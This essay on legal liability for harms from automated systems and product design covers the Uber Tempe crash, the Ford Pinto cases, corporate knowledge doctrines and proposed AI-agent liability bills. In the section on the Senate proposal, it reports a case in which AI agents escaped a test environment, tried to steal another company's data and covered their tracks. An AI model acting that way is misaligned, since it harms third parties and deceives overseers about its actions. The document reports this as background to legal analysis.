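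The moral change comes earlier than the legal one. Once a flag has linked a meaningful risk to one account, the company has reached a new stage in Frick's sense and needs a justification for how it treats that user. It can often respond with little effort, by having the chatbot refuse to discuss methods, show a crisis line or end a role-play. If 12 percent of flagged users are in crisis, it would be wrong to send the police to all of them, since about seven of every eight visits would be to people who were not in crisis. It is much harder to justify letting the chatbot continue unchanged.

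A company might try to avoid this burden by not running a classifier, so that its knowledge remains statistical. That shouldn't make it less culpable under Simons's distinction. Leaving out the classifier is a design-time choice, and if a cheap one would prevent many deaths, that choice exposes every user in crisis to a risk the company can't justify. But a company that runs the classifier accumulates a long list of flagged accounts and dates, and after a user dies, the flag on that user's account will be much easier to explain to a jury than a decision not to build a classifier.

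## Criminal guilt in companies and the time between design and harm

A list of flagged accounts may persuade a jury to award damages, but it is not enough to convict anyone of a crime. A prosecutor who can show that somebody at a company knew of a serious danger must still connect that person's state of mind to the death, which is difficult for three reasons. The designers did their work months before anyone was hurt. Other people, such as a safety driver who looked away from the road, made choices in the meantime. And the thinking at a company is divided among many employees, so perhaps none of them understood the whole danger.

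### A guilty mind at the time of the act

Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind at the time of the defendant's conduct, but the harm can come much later. A man who runs over his neighbor by accident and is glad afterwards hasn't murdered him, because he had no intent to kill when he was driving. Someone who mails a parcel bomb is guilty of murder even if he has forgotten about it by the time it kills someone, because he had the intent when he mailed it. Similarly, a developer who releases a system while consciously disregarding an unjustifiable risk has the required state of mind at the required time, even if she is asleep at home when the system injures somebody.

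The delay is a problem when the fault and the conduct happen at different times. Suppose an executive cancels a testing program in March to save money, and in September the company releases a car with a defect that the tests would have revealed. Nobody knows about the defect at that point. If anyone is seriously culpable, it is because of what the executive did in March.

Courts have based guilt on a choice made before the harm occurred. In 1955 Emil Decina had an epileptic seizure while driving in Buffalo, and his car ran onto the sidewalk and killed four children. He was unable to choose anything at the moment of the crash, but New York's highest court upheld the indictment in *People v. Decina* (1956) because he knew he was prone to seizures and had decided to drive alone anyway. A dissenting judge objected that the statute punished reckless driving, and that an unconscious man cannot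 drive recklessly.

Philosophers also call this tracing. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), use it to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he was too drunk to avoid. Manuel Vargas objects in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often couldn't have foreseen where their earlier choices would lead. He imagines Jeff, who makes himself into a jerk at 15 because he thinks it will impress girls. Decades later, as a manager, Jeff lays off his staff with casual cruelty. It seems right to blame him, but at 15 he couldn't reasonably have foreseen that his choice would affect how he laid people off.

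Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Jeff needed to foresee only that a jerk would treat people badly, and he could have foreseen that. Whether the same reply works against the executive depends on how specifically she must have been able to foresee the harm. She could easily have foreseen that less testing would leave more faults undetected, but it would have been much harder to foresee that the car would mistake a cyclist for a parked van at dusk. If being able to foresee more undetected faults is enough to convict, almost any cut to a safety budget could support a homicide charge. It would be fairer to require that she had some idea of the kind of danger the tests were meant to catch.

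The opposite problem, in which the act comes before the guilty mind, arises when a developer releases a system innocently and learns of the danger later. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), which followed the same sequence, a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smoldering, and moved to another room without doing anything about it. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because a person who accidentally creates a danger and then becomes aware of it has a duty to try to counteract it.

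This principle fits software fairly well. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps supplying it every day, so what the company knows on a given day coincides with its conduct that day. It can also usually change or withdraw the system within hours. A company that has published a model's weights for anyone to download lacks this control, and once it learns of a danger, it may be able to do little except warn people.

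### Indiana's prosecution of Ford

The timing of the company's actions and state of mind largely determined what charges prosecutors could bring in the best-known criminal trial of a manufacturer over a design. On August 10, 1978, a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind on a highway in northern Indiana. The car caught fire, and Judy Ulrich, her sister Lyn and their cousin Donna, all teenagers, died of their burns. The Pinto's fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. A grand jury in Elkhart County indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide.

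Ford designed the car years before Indiana adopted the version of the law that the prosecutor relied on. *Corporate Crime Under Attack* (1987), by the criminologist Francis Cullen and his co-authors, explains that the state therefore had to argue that Ford had recklessly failed to repair the car or warn its owners during the 41 days between July 1, 1978, when the law changed, and the crash. Evidence about the design could help show why Ford had a duty to do so, but the design itself was not the crime. Ford had announced a recall in June, but the Ulrich family's notice did not arrive until after the girls had died.

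The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980. The defense had argued that the Pinto was stopped or nearly stopped when the van hit it at about 50 miles per hour, and that other small cars of the time would have fared no better. It also presented evidence that Ford was carrying out the recall as fast as it could. The judge kept most of Ford's internal documents and many of its crash tests from the jury, largely because they concerned other model years. Some jurors said afterwards that they disliked the car's design but did not think the state had proved its narrower case.

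The acquittal is therefore weak evidence about how a jury would treat deliberate design choices, because this jury never had to judge them. A California civil jury had punished Ford over the Pinto in 1978, under a lower standard of proof and with much fuller evidence. Even a conviction would have cost Ford at most $30,000 in fines. The case does show that a prosecutor who can't prosecute a company for the original decision may have to rely on a short period in which the company was already trying to fix the problem.

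### Other people's choices

To convict someone of homicide, prosecutors must prove that the defendant caused the death in a way the law recognizes. Courts are reluctant to find this when another person's free choice or a freak event came between the defendant's conduct and the death. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife, for example, is not usually guilty of homicide if the customer kills someone with it. An intervening choice or event matters much less if the defendant should have guarded against it.

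In November 1942, a busboy at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston lit a match to see while replacing a light bulb, and a fire broke out that killed almost 500 people. Many could not escape because emergency exits were locked or hidden. The owner, Barnett Welansky, had been in the hospital for nearly two weeks, but in *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), Massachusetts's highest court upheld his conviction for involuntary manslaughter. Prosecutors didn't have to show that he was responsible for starting the fire, because he had arranged the building in a way that would trap people once one started.

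New York's highest court was much stricter in *People v. Warner-Lambert Co.* (1980). Six workers died when dust exploded in a chewing gum factory, months after the company's insurer had warned it about the dust. The court dismissed the charges against the company and several of its managers because the evidence didn't show that they could have foreseen what set off the explosion. The court held that knowing of a general risk of explosion was not enough.

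The two decisions are hard to reconcile. Under New York's approach, many developers would avoid conviction, because they know that their systems sometimes fail but seldom know what will trigger a particular failure. Under *Welansky*, the trigger matters less if the designer has removed the means of escape. A developer that disables an emergency brake, for example, has made many mistakes more likely to be fatal, whoever makes them.

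### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It changed its classification of her several times, among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she was about to walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

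Uber had also made two deliberate decisions about braking. The first was to make the car wait one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid needless emergency stops. At its speed of about 43 miles per hour, the car would travel more than 60 feet in that second. The second was to have the car only slow gradually and sound an alert if hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

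The agency concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its safety drivers among the contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had video of its drivers at work, but managers rarely watched it.

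An Arizona prosecutor had announced in March 2019, eight months before this report came out, that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of probation. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, the legal scholar Bo regards the case as typical of a tendency to hold the users of autonomous vehicles responsible rather than the people who program them.

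Vasquez freely chose not to pay attention, but her choice was foreseeable. People who supervise a machine that rarely needs them tend to stop paying attention, and the main reason to supervise a safety driver is to prevent this. So her choice probably shouldn't have ended the inquiry into Uber's responsibility. Charging the company would still have been difficult, because prosecutors would have had to prove that its conduct was a gross departure from reasonable care. The one-second delay had a legitimate purpose, since a test car that keeps braking for plastic bags may cause crashes. But the delay was much harder to defend in a car with one unsupervised driver and no other emergency braking. The danger came mostly from the combination of these decisions, which different people may have made.

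### When programmers are in control

Bo offers a test for when an individual programmer could be criminally responsible for such a crash. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and the risk that led to the harm must have fallen within the programmer's "functional obligations", roughly the duties of the job. If both are true, the programmer had enough control for the law to treat the programming as a cause of the harm. Prosecutors would still have to prove recklessness or whatever other state of mind the crime requires.

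She applies the idea to the ways a self-driving car can go wrong. If the car fails to identify an object because programmers designed the algorithm badly, they may well be criminally responsible. If it fails because someone labeled the training images incorrectly, she thinks the programmer arguably could not foresee the risk and did not control what the car did. Other risks come from users, hackers, bystanders and the technology that vehicles use to communicate.

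On this test, the programmers of the Uber car look fairly exposed to liability. Anybody who has driven in a city can foresee that people will cross in the middle of a block, and making the car respond to them was presumably somebody's job. The risk from a deliberate one-second delay was also foreseeable, and dealing with it was presumably somebody's job too.

Bo may be too generous about mislabeled data. A team that trains a car on a million labeled images can estimate how many labels are wrong, even though it can't predict which ones. If 2 percent are wrong and the team checks 1,000 at random, it should find about 20 errors. The chance of finding none is 0.98^1000, or less than one in 100 million. Programmers who never checked have a weak claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

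The requirement about duties has a different weakness, because companies decide what their employees' duties are. If the perception team is responsible for detecting objects, the planning team for braking and the operations team for safety drivers, making sure their work fits together may be no one's job. Bo accepts that "programmer" is a simplification, since data labelers, component makers and many others contribute to a car, and that having so many contributors may make it hard to single out individuals.

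In *The Google Made Me Do It*, Westbrook (2017) is more willing to charge the manufacturer itself. His proposed system of "products culpability" sorts offenses into four groups. The human operator would pay the ticket for a minor traffic violation. The operator would also be liable for crimes that require no guilty mind, but could then try to recover the cost from the manufacturer. Crimes of intent would still require proof of intent. For negligent homicide, the manufacturer could be liable, depending on the facts. This would have let prosecutors ask a jury to judge Uber's decisions as well as Vasquez's, but it leaves open how a manufacturer can be negligent, let alone reckless, if it has no mind of its own.

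### Whose mind is the company's?

Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), American federal courts have held a corporation guilty of crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The Model Penal Code makes conviction harder for most serious crimes, including homicide, by requiring that the board or a senior manager authorized, committed or recklessly tolerated the offense.

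Both rules need at least one guilty person, so they are hard to apply to a company in which nobody knew enough to be guilty. Suppose one engineer knows that a car often loses track of people crossing outside a crosswalk. Another knows that it waits a second before braking, and an operations manager knows that the safety drivers are often on their phones. Anyone who knew all three facts would see that the car was likely to kill somebody, but nobody knows all three.

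The collective knowledge doctrine lets a court add together what different employees knew and attribute the total to the company. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 each by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't be able to escape liability by doing so.

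Critics doubt the case supports so much. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that it was really about willful blindness, which is deliberately avoiding knowledge of something one suspects. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let the government prove a company's guilty knowledge by adding together what innocent employees knew. That was a civil fraud case, but the court's concern applies with more force to crimes, where a company could be found guilty because it "knew" something that no one connected with it had ever thought.

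There is also a logical difficulty with combining people's beliefs, which Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss in *Group Agency* (2011). Imagine that three members of a release committee have these opinions about a test car:

| Member | The car often misses pedestrians | The safety driver often isn't watching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
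| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority believes each of the two facts that make the car dangerous, but only Ana believes both. If the committee votes on each fact separately, the company appears to know that its car is very dangerous, but if it votes on whether both are true, the company appears to believe the opposite. Whether the company "knew" of the danger therefore depends on how the committee voted, which seems a poor basis for deciding whether the company is guilty of homicide.

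Adding facts together is easier to defend when the crime only requires a company to know something that it had a duty to find out, as the bank did. But recklessness requires consciously disregarding a risk, and nobody in the first example was aware of the combined danger. The company's fault was giving no one the job of putting the facts together, which is a serious kind of negligence. If managers kept the teams apart so that nobody would find out, they are culpable for that, and prosecutors can use willful blindness instead of adding facts together.

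This is also a problem for Lin's argument, which treats "the programmer" as one person with months to think. A company may spend 100,000 hours designing a car without any employee spending an hour on the danger that eventually kills someone.

Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 does not require proof of a guilty mind. An organization commits the crime if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care, and if senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Juries may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices within the organization encouraged the failure. Such attitudes and practices are quite close to what the American investigators meant by Uber's inadequate safety culture. The punishment is usually a large fine, and no individual goes to prison under the Act.

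### Punishing lies about safety

Legislators can avoid most of these problems by making it a crime to mislead the authorities about a danger. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, companies that seek or hold permission to put self-driving vehicles on the road commit an offense if they give the regulator false or misleading safety information, or withhold safety information they must provide. A company has a defense if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

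The crime is complete when the company misleads the regulator, so the delay before a crash doesn't matter. A safety driver's behavior doesn't matter either, unless prosecutors charge the more serious version of the offense. That version applies when someone dies or is seriously injured as a result of the kind of danger the information concerned, and it carries a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. The Act addresses divided responsibility by requiring the company to nominate an individual to answer for its safety information. That person can be guilty too, as can a senior manager who consented to the deception. When the Act passed in May 2024, much of the scheme still needed detailed regulations before it could operate.

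American prosecutors have used older laws in a similar way. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to federal regulators that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors did not need to decide whether anyone at Cruise was culpable for programming the car to pull over after a collision.

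An offense of this kind punishes a developer for lying about a danger, regardless of how long it deliberated, even if it spent only an afternoon on the question. A developer that studies the danger for a year, reports it honestly and goes ahead commits no offense. That seems sensible, although it depends on a regulator who understands the information and can refuse permission.

### The Senate proposal on AI agents

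In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a broader approach for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies had disclosed several cases of their models breaking into other organizations' computers. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents in one case escaped from a test environment, tried to steal data from the AI company Hugging Face and covered their tracks.

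The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. As 葉 describes the bill, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to set reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) summarizes the bill more simply, as making companies responsible for reckless design and users responsible for reckless deployment.

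Those two standards differ, since "should have known" describes negligence. But the difference may matter little for the leading companies, which test their models for hacking ability and will normally know when a model has it. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. If a jury could apply the ordinary civil standard of care to that question, people could go to prison for ordinary carelessness. Ferzan and Alexander would reject that outright, and even the Model Penal Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care.

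The bill would make prosecution easier because prosecutors would not have to prove that a person intended the attack. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, since legislators wrote that requirement for human perpetrators. An AI agent has no guilty mind in law, and there may be no human hacker to convict. Because the agent has no guilty mind, it is also hard for a developer to argue that the agent's "choice" relieves the developer of responsibility, as another person's choice might. Hawley told the hearing that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage.

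According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm also recommended letting victims sue over attacks by AI agents, and imposing strict civil liability on developers and deployers when such an attack causes death or serious physical injury.

The senators defended their plan mainly as a way to change how companies behave. They argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Murphy announced in a press release, which Targeted News Service carried on October 1, that developers would have to prioritize safety "or Face Prison Time". Like Mannheimer's defense of the premeditation test, the incentive argument could justify harsher punishment without showing that developers are guiltier than other people.

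The bill was at a very early stage in early October. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse reported a day later that they had announced plans to do so. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee put more emphasis on keeping up with China, and President Trump had just secured voluntary safety commitments from the industry.

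The GUARD Act, a narrower bill that Hawley also leads, would make it a crime for companies to knowingly offer minors AI companions that solicit or produce sexual content, according to *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. A prosecutor would have to prove what the company knew about its product and its customers, but not that the design caused a later injury.

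### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of OpenAI and then expanded it to consider possible criminal charges. Uthmeier also brought a civil lawsuit against the company on June 1, 2026, and made a further filing in that case in late September. As of those reports, the criminal investigation had not led to a prosecution.

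Existing law would make charges difficult. Helping someone commit a crime is itself a crime, but the helper must generally intend the crime to succeed. A company whose chatbot answers a killer's questions normally has no such intention, and knowing that some of its millions of users would ask for that kind of help is not enough.

Uthmeier seems to recognize the gap. On September 8, with the investigation already underway, he said he would push for new laws (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). He wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products "aid or abet crimes" (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*). He argues that companies must answer for how they design and control the technology, as well as for how people use it (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal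 penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*).

If such a law made a company guilty whenever its chatbot helped a criminal, the company could be convicted over a single answer that got past excellent safeguards. If the law also required prosecutors to prove that the company knew of a specific weakness and had no good reason to leave it in place, the crime would be much closer to recklessness. Prosecutors would then need the company's test results and the minutes of its release meetings, and they would have to identify someone who had read both.

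## Punishing a company for having weighed the risk

The test results and minutes that a prosecutor would look for can also greatly increase what a company has to pay in a civil lawsuit. A jury that finds a company liable awards compensation for the victim's losses. If the company behaved badly enough, the jury can add punitive damages to punish it and deter others. Punitive damages are the closest civil law comes to treating deliberation as an aggravating factor. In several famous American cases, the plaintiffs relied on a document in which the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save.

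### Malice without an intention to harm

Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a jury may award punitive damages only if the plaintiff proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Cases against manufacturers usually depend on proof of malice. In the text that FindLaw publishes, malice includes both conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury and "despicable conduct" carried on with "a willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been at fault in one of these ways.

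Conscious disregard does not require a wish to hurt anyone. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that driving while drunk can be malicious, although a drunk driver normally hopes to get home without hitting anyone. *Punitive Damages* (2007), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, requires that the person be aware of the probable dangerous consequences of the conduct and deliberately fail to avoid them. This standard is close to recklessness in the Model Penal Code, and neither depends on how long the person thought.

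The word "disregard" fits a drunk driver better than a company that has studied a danger. A company that spends six months estimating how many people a design will burn has considered their safety, so it disregarded that safety only if it gave it far too little weight. To decide whether it did, a jury has to look at the company's reasons as well as its knowledge.

### *Grimshaw v. Ford*

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw from Anaheim to Barstow, California, when her six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled in the middle lane of a freeway. The driver of a Ford Galaxie braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour but could not avoid hitting the Pinto from behind. The Pinto burst into flames. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns over his whole body and lost parts of several fingers and of his left ear.

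The fullest official account of Ford's conduct is the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). The court had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the side that won at trial, so its account is harsher than a neutral history would be. Ford was rushing to develop a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. To fit the stylists' plans, the engineers had to put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of crushable space between the axle and the bumper. The bumper was little more than a strip of chrome, and exposed bolts on the axle housing could puncture the tank if a collision pushed it forward.

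Ford's own crash tests revealed the problem. Tanks leaked badly when Ford tested the car at 21 miles per hour, whereas prototypes with a rubber bladder inside the tank passed a similar test. Many of the possible fixes were cheap:

- A shield between the axle housing and the tank would have cost $2.35 per car.
- A shock-absorbing "flak suit" for the tank would have cost $4, and a nylon bladder between $5.25 and $8.
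- Reinforcing the rear, smoothing the axle housing, improving the bumper and adding eight inches of crush space would have cost $15.30 altogether. This would have protected the tank from a car like the Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and the fixes but went ahead to save money. In April 1971 managers discussed a report that recommended leaving flak suits and bladders out of the affected cars until 1976 to save $10.9 million. The engineers still hoped that further work would make these parts cheaper or unnecessary.

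After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge thought the punitive award was excessive and told Grimshaw to accept $3.5 million or face a new trial. Both sides appealed, and the appeals court left the reduced award in place. The reduced award was 1.4 times the compensation and about 0.05 percent of Ford's net worth. Gray's family received about $560,000 and no punitive damages, because California did not allow them in wrongful-death lawsuits.

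Ford argued on appeal that malice required an intention to injure somebody. The court disagreed, partly because a mass manufacturer might find it more profitable to compensate victims than to fix a defect. Ford also objected that the judge had told jurors to consider whether Ford disregarded the "possible" results of its conduct. It argued that nearly any design decision could meet that test, because a safer design is almost always possible. The court agreed that "probable" would have been more accurate, but thought the mistake was harmless because the plaintiffs had argued that injuries were virtually certain.

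Requiring probable harm protects manufacturers less than it seems to, because two million cars on the road will probably hurt somebody under almost any design. A court must therefore also consider how large the avoidable risk was and why the company accepted it. California's law now focuses more on these questions. According to a court ruling published by Trellis, the legislature added the words "despicable" and "willful" in 1987 and raised the standard of proof to clear and convincing evidence, a standard the *Grimshaw* court had refused to require.

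### The Pinto memo

Popular accounts of the case usually center on another document. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had delayed the improvements for eight years because an internal analysis, which put a price on human life, found that making them sooner would be unprofitable. A teaching handout from AGSM, a business school, gives the figures. The benefits of the change were 180 fewer burn deaths at $200,000 each, 180 fewer serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 fewer burned vehicles at $700 each, or about $49.5 million. The cost was $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or $137.5 million. According to the handout, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto based on this analysis.

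That conclusion is wrong, as the law professor Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were the yearly sales of all manufacturers in the United States, not just Ford's. Ford prepared the memo in 1973 for federal regulators who were considering a new safety standard, so it can't have influenced the design of a car that had been on sale since 1970. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall record for fatal fires was about average for its time, although the car did worse in rear-end collisions.

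Schwartz says the $200,000 was the regulators' estimate of what a death cost society, but the economist Kip Viscusi writes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) that Ford took the figure from typical court awards. Viscusi also says that lawyers used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous. The appeals court, however, based its account of what managers knew on the crash tests, Copp's testimony and earlier reports.

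Whatever its source, $200,000 was much too low for deciding how safe to make a car. Court awards mainly replace a family's lost income. To decide how much to spend on safety, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. For example, if each of 10,000 workers receives $910 for taking a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the group receives $9.1 million for one expected death. Viscusi puts such values at roughly ten times a worker's lost earnings.

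The difference could easily have reversed Ford's real decision. Fitting two million Pintos with the $15.30 package would have cost about $31 million. At $200,000 per death, the package would have had to prevent 153 deaths to be worthwhile. At $1.6 million, which is roughly today's official value in 1970 dollars, 19 would have been enough. Federal investigators had linked 27 deaths to fires in rear-ended Pintos by 1977, and this calculation counts only deaths, not injuries to survivors such as Grimshaw. So although the memo was not the reason for the design, there is a good case that Ford should have spent the money.

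### The verdicts against Chrysler and General Motors

In 1994, six-year-old Sergio Jimenez was riding without a seat belt in a Dodge minivan in Charleston, South Carolina, when his mother ran a red light. Another car hit the van at less than 15 miles per hour. The van rolled over, the rear door opened, and Sergio was thrown out and died. A stronger latch would have cost Chrysler 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. In 1997, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages.

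In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi presents this as a case in which a jury punished a company for trading off risk against cost. But the family's lawyers made a worse accusation, that Chrysler had calculated it would cost less to conceal the defect and fight lawsuits than to admit the problem and fix it. A company that does this is deceiving its customers, and it would deserve condemnation even if nobody had written down the numbers. But in 2001 a federal appeals court held that the evidence could not support punitive damages, and ordered a new trial on the rest of the case.

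The largest of these verdicts came from a Los Angeles jury in 1999. A speeding drunk driver had hit Patricia Anderson's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind. The car caught fire, and she, her four children and a family friend were severely burned. The jury ordered General Motors to pay them $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages.

Much of the case against GM depended on a two-page analysis that the engineer Edward Ivey wrote in 1973. He valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car, though he added that a human life is beyond price. The plaintiffs said that moving the tank farther from the bumper would have cost $8.59. By Ivey's figures the change wasn't worth making, but Viscusi shows that a value of $7 million per life, in line with the research available at the time of the trial, raises the benefit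 to $77 per car. On the same assumptions, the change is worth making at any value above about $780,000 per life.

The trial judge reduced the punitive award to about $1.1 billion. GM appealed, and the parties later settled for an undisclosed sum.

Appeals courts have upheld some awards based on a company's cost estimates. In a case about a Ford Mustang II that caught fire, a Georgia court upheld $8 million in punitive damages, citing a memo that recommended deferring safety measures to save $20.9 million. In a Texas case, judges overturned a punitive award over a seat belt part because federal regulators had found similar parts acceptable. Both decisions seem to depend on how justifiable the company's choice was, not on whether it had estimated the costs.

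### Viscusi's experiments

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how people react when a company has analyzed a risk. He gave each of almost 500 jury-eligible adults one of several descriptions of a fatal defect in a car. In the main scenarios, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the electrical system for $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in total, which is $4 million per life saved. The company kept the old design, and courts ordered it to pay the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. It then fixed the problem in later cars. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any, and how much.

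In one version, the company did no analysis. It thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one, and its car had one of the best safety records in its class. In two others, the company compared the costs and benefits of the new design before rejecting it. It valued each life at $800,000, the amount of the court award, in one of these versions and at $3 million, the value federal regulators then used, in the other.

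Viscusi (2002) then added two more versions, and over 100 people read each one. In the first, a staff engineer had done a cost-benefit study, but the company said it had never used the study to design the car. In the second, the company explained that similar studies had led it to reinforce doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money.

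| What the company did | Share awarding punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per life | No lower | $10 million |
| Engineer's study that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis with an explanation of its benefits | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued lives most highly received the harshest punishment. Viscusi argues that the $3 million acted as an anchor, a number that pulls people's estimates toward it. Jurors who wanted to give the company a stronger incentive than its own figure would then have had to choose a higher number. This is plausible, and it is hard to think of a moral reason to punish a company almost three times as severely because it valued its customers' lives nearly four times as highly.

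The evidence that analysis makes people more likely to punish a company at all is weaker. In an abstract of the working paper, Viscusi reported that analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but in the published abstract he claimed only that even sound analysis did not make them less likely. Since 85 percent of participants punished the company when it had done no analysis, there was little room for an increase. The apparent benefit of explaining the analysis is also uncertain. If about 100 people read each version, the nine-point difference between 85 and 76 percent has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

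In a second experiment in 2002, Viscusi gave mock jurors model instructions for setting economically efficient awards, which they were unwilling or unable to follow. By the economic standard he favors, the company deserved no punishment, because preventing each death would have cost $4 million and the official value of preventing a death was only $3 million. The jurors' reluctance to accept this looks more reasonable now, because the value regulators currently use is higher than the company's cost of preventing each death, even after adjusting for inflation.

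### What the critics dispute

Viscusi thinks hindsight distorts jurors' judgment because they see a dead child and a 50-cent part, while the company saw a small probability spread over a very large number of cars. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the experimental results but doubts that hindsight bias explains them. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning that it happened. Participants in every version of the experiment knew that people had died, so that knowledge can't by itself explain why some versions produced larger awards. Viscusi also had no evidence that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely.

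MacCoun suggests that some of the results may reflect a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas about blame. Another critic, the law professor Neal Feigenson, objects in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003) to judging jurors by whether they deter harm efficiently, because punitive damages also serve as retribution for reprehensible behavior. A juror might accept that a company's calculations were correct and still think it owed its customers more than a correct calculation. But this doesn't easily justify the increase from $3.5 million to $10 million, unless the juror found the regulators' method more offensive than the cheaper one.

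The scenarios also included very little of the companies' defense. Neil Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, reviews a series of studies of punitive damages, including Viscusi's, and criticizes their trial descriptions as very short and heavily favorable to the plaintiffs. They left out the defendant's arguments and the smaller award it would propose. In a real trial, the carmaker's lawyers might spend days on its safety record and on what else it could have done with $40 million. The median award fell when participants read just a few sentences of this kind, which suggests that the omission matters.

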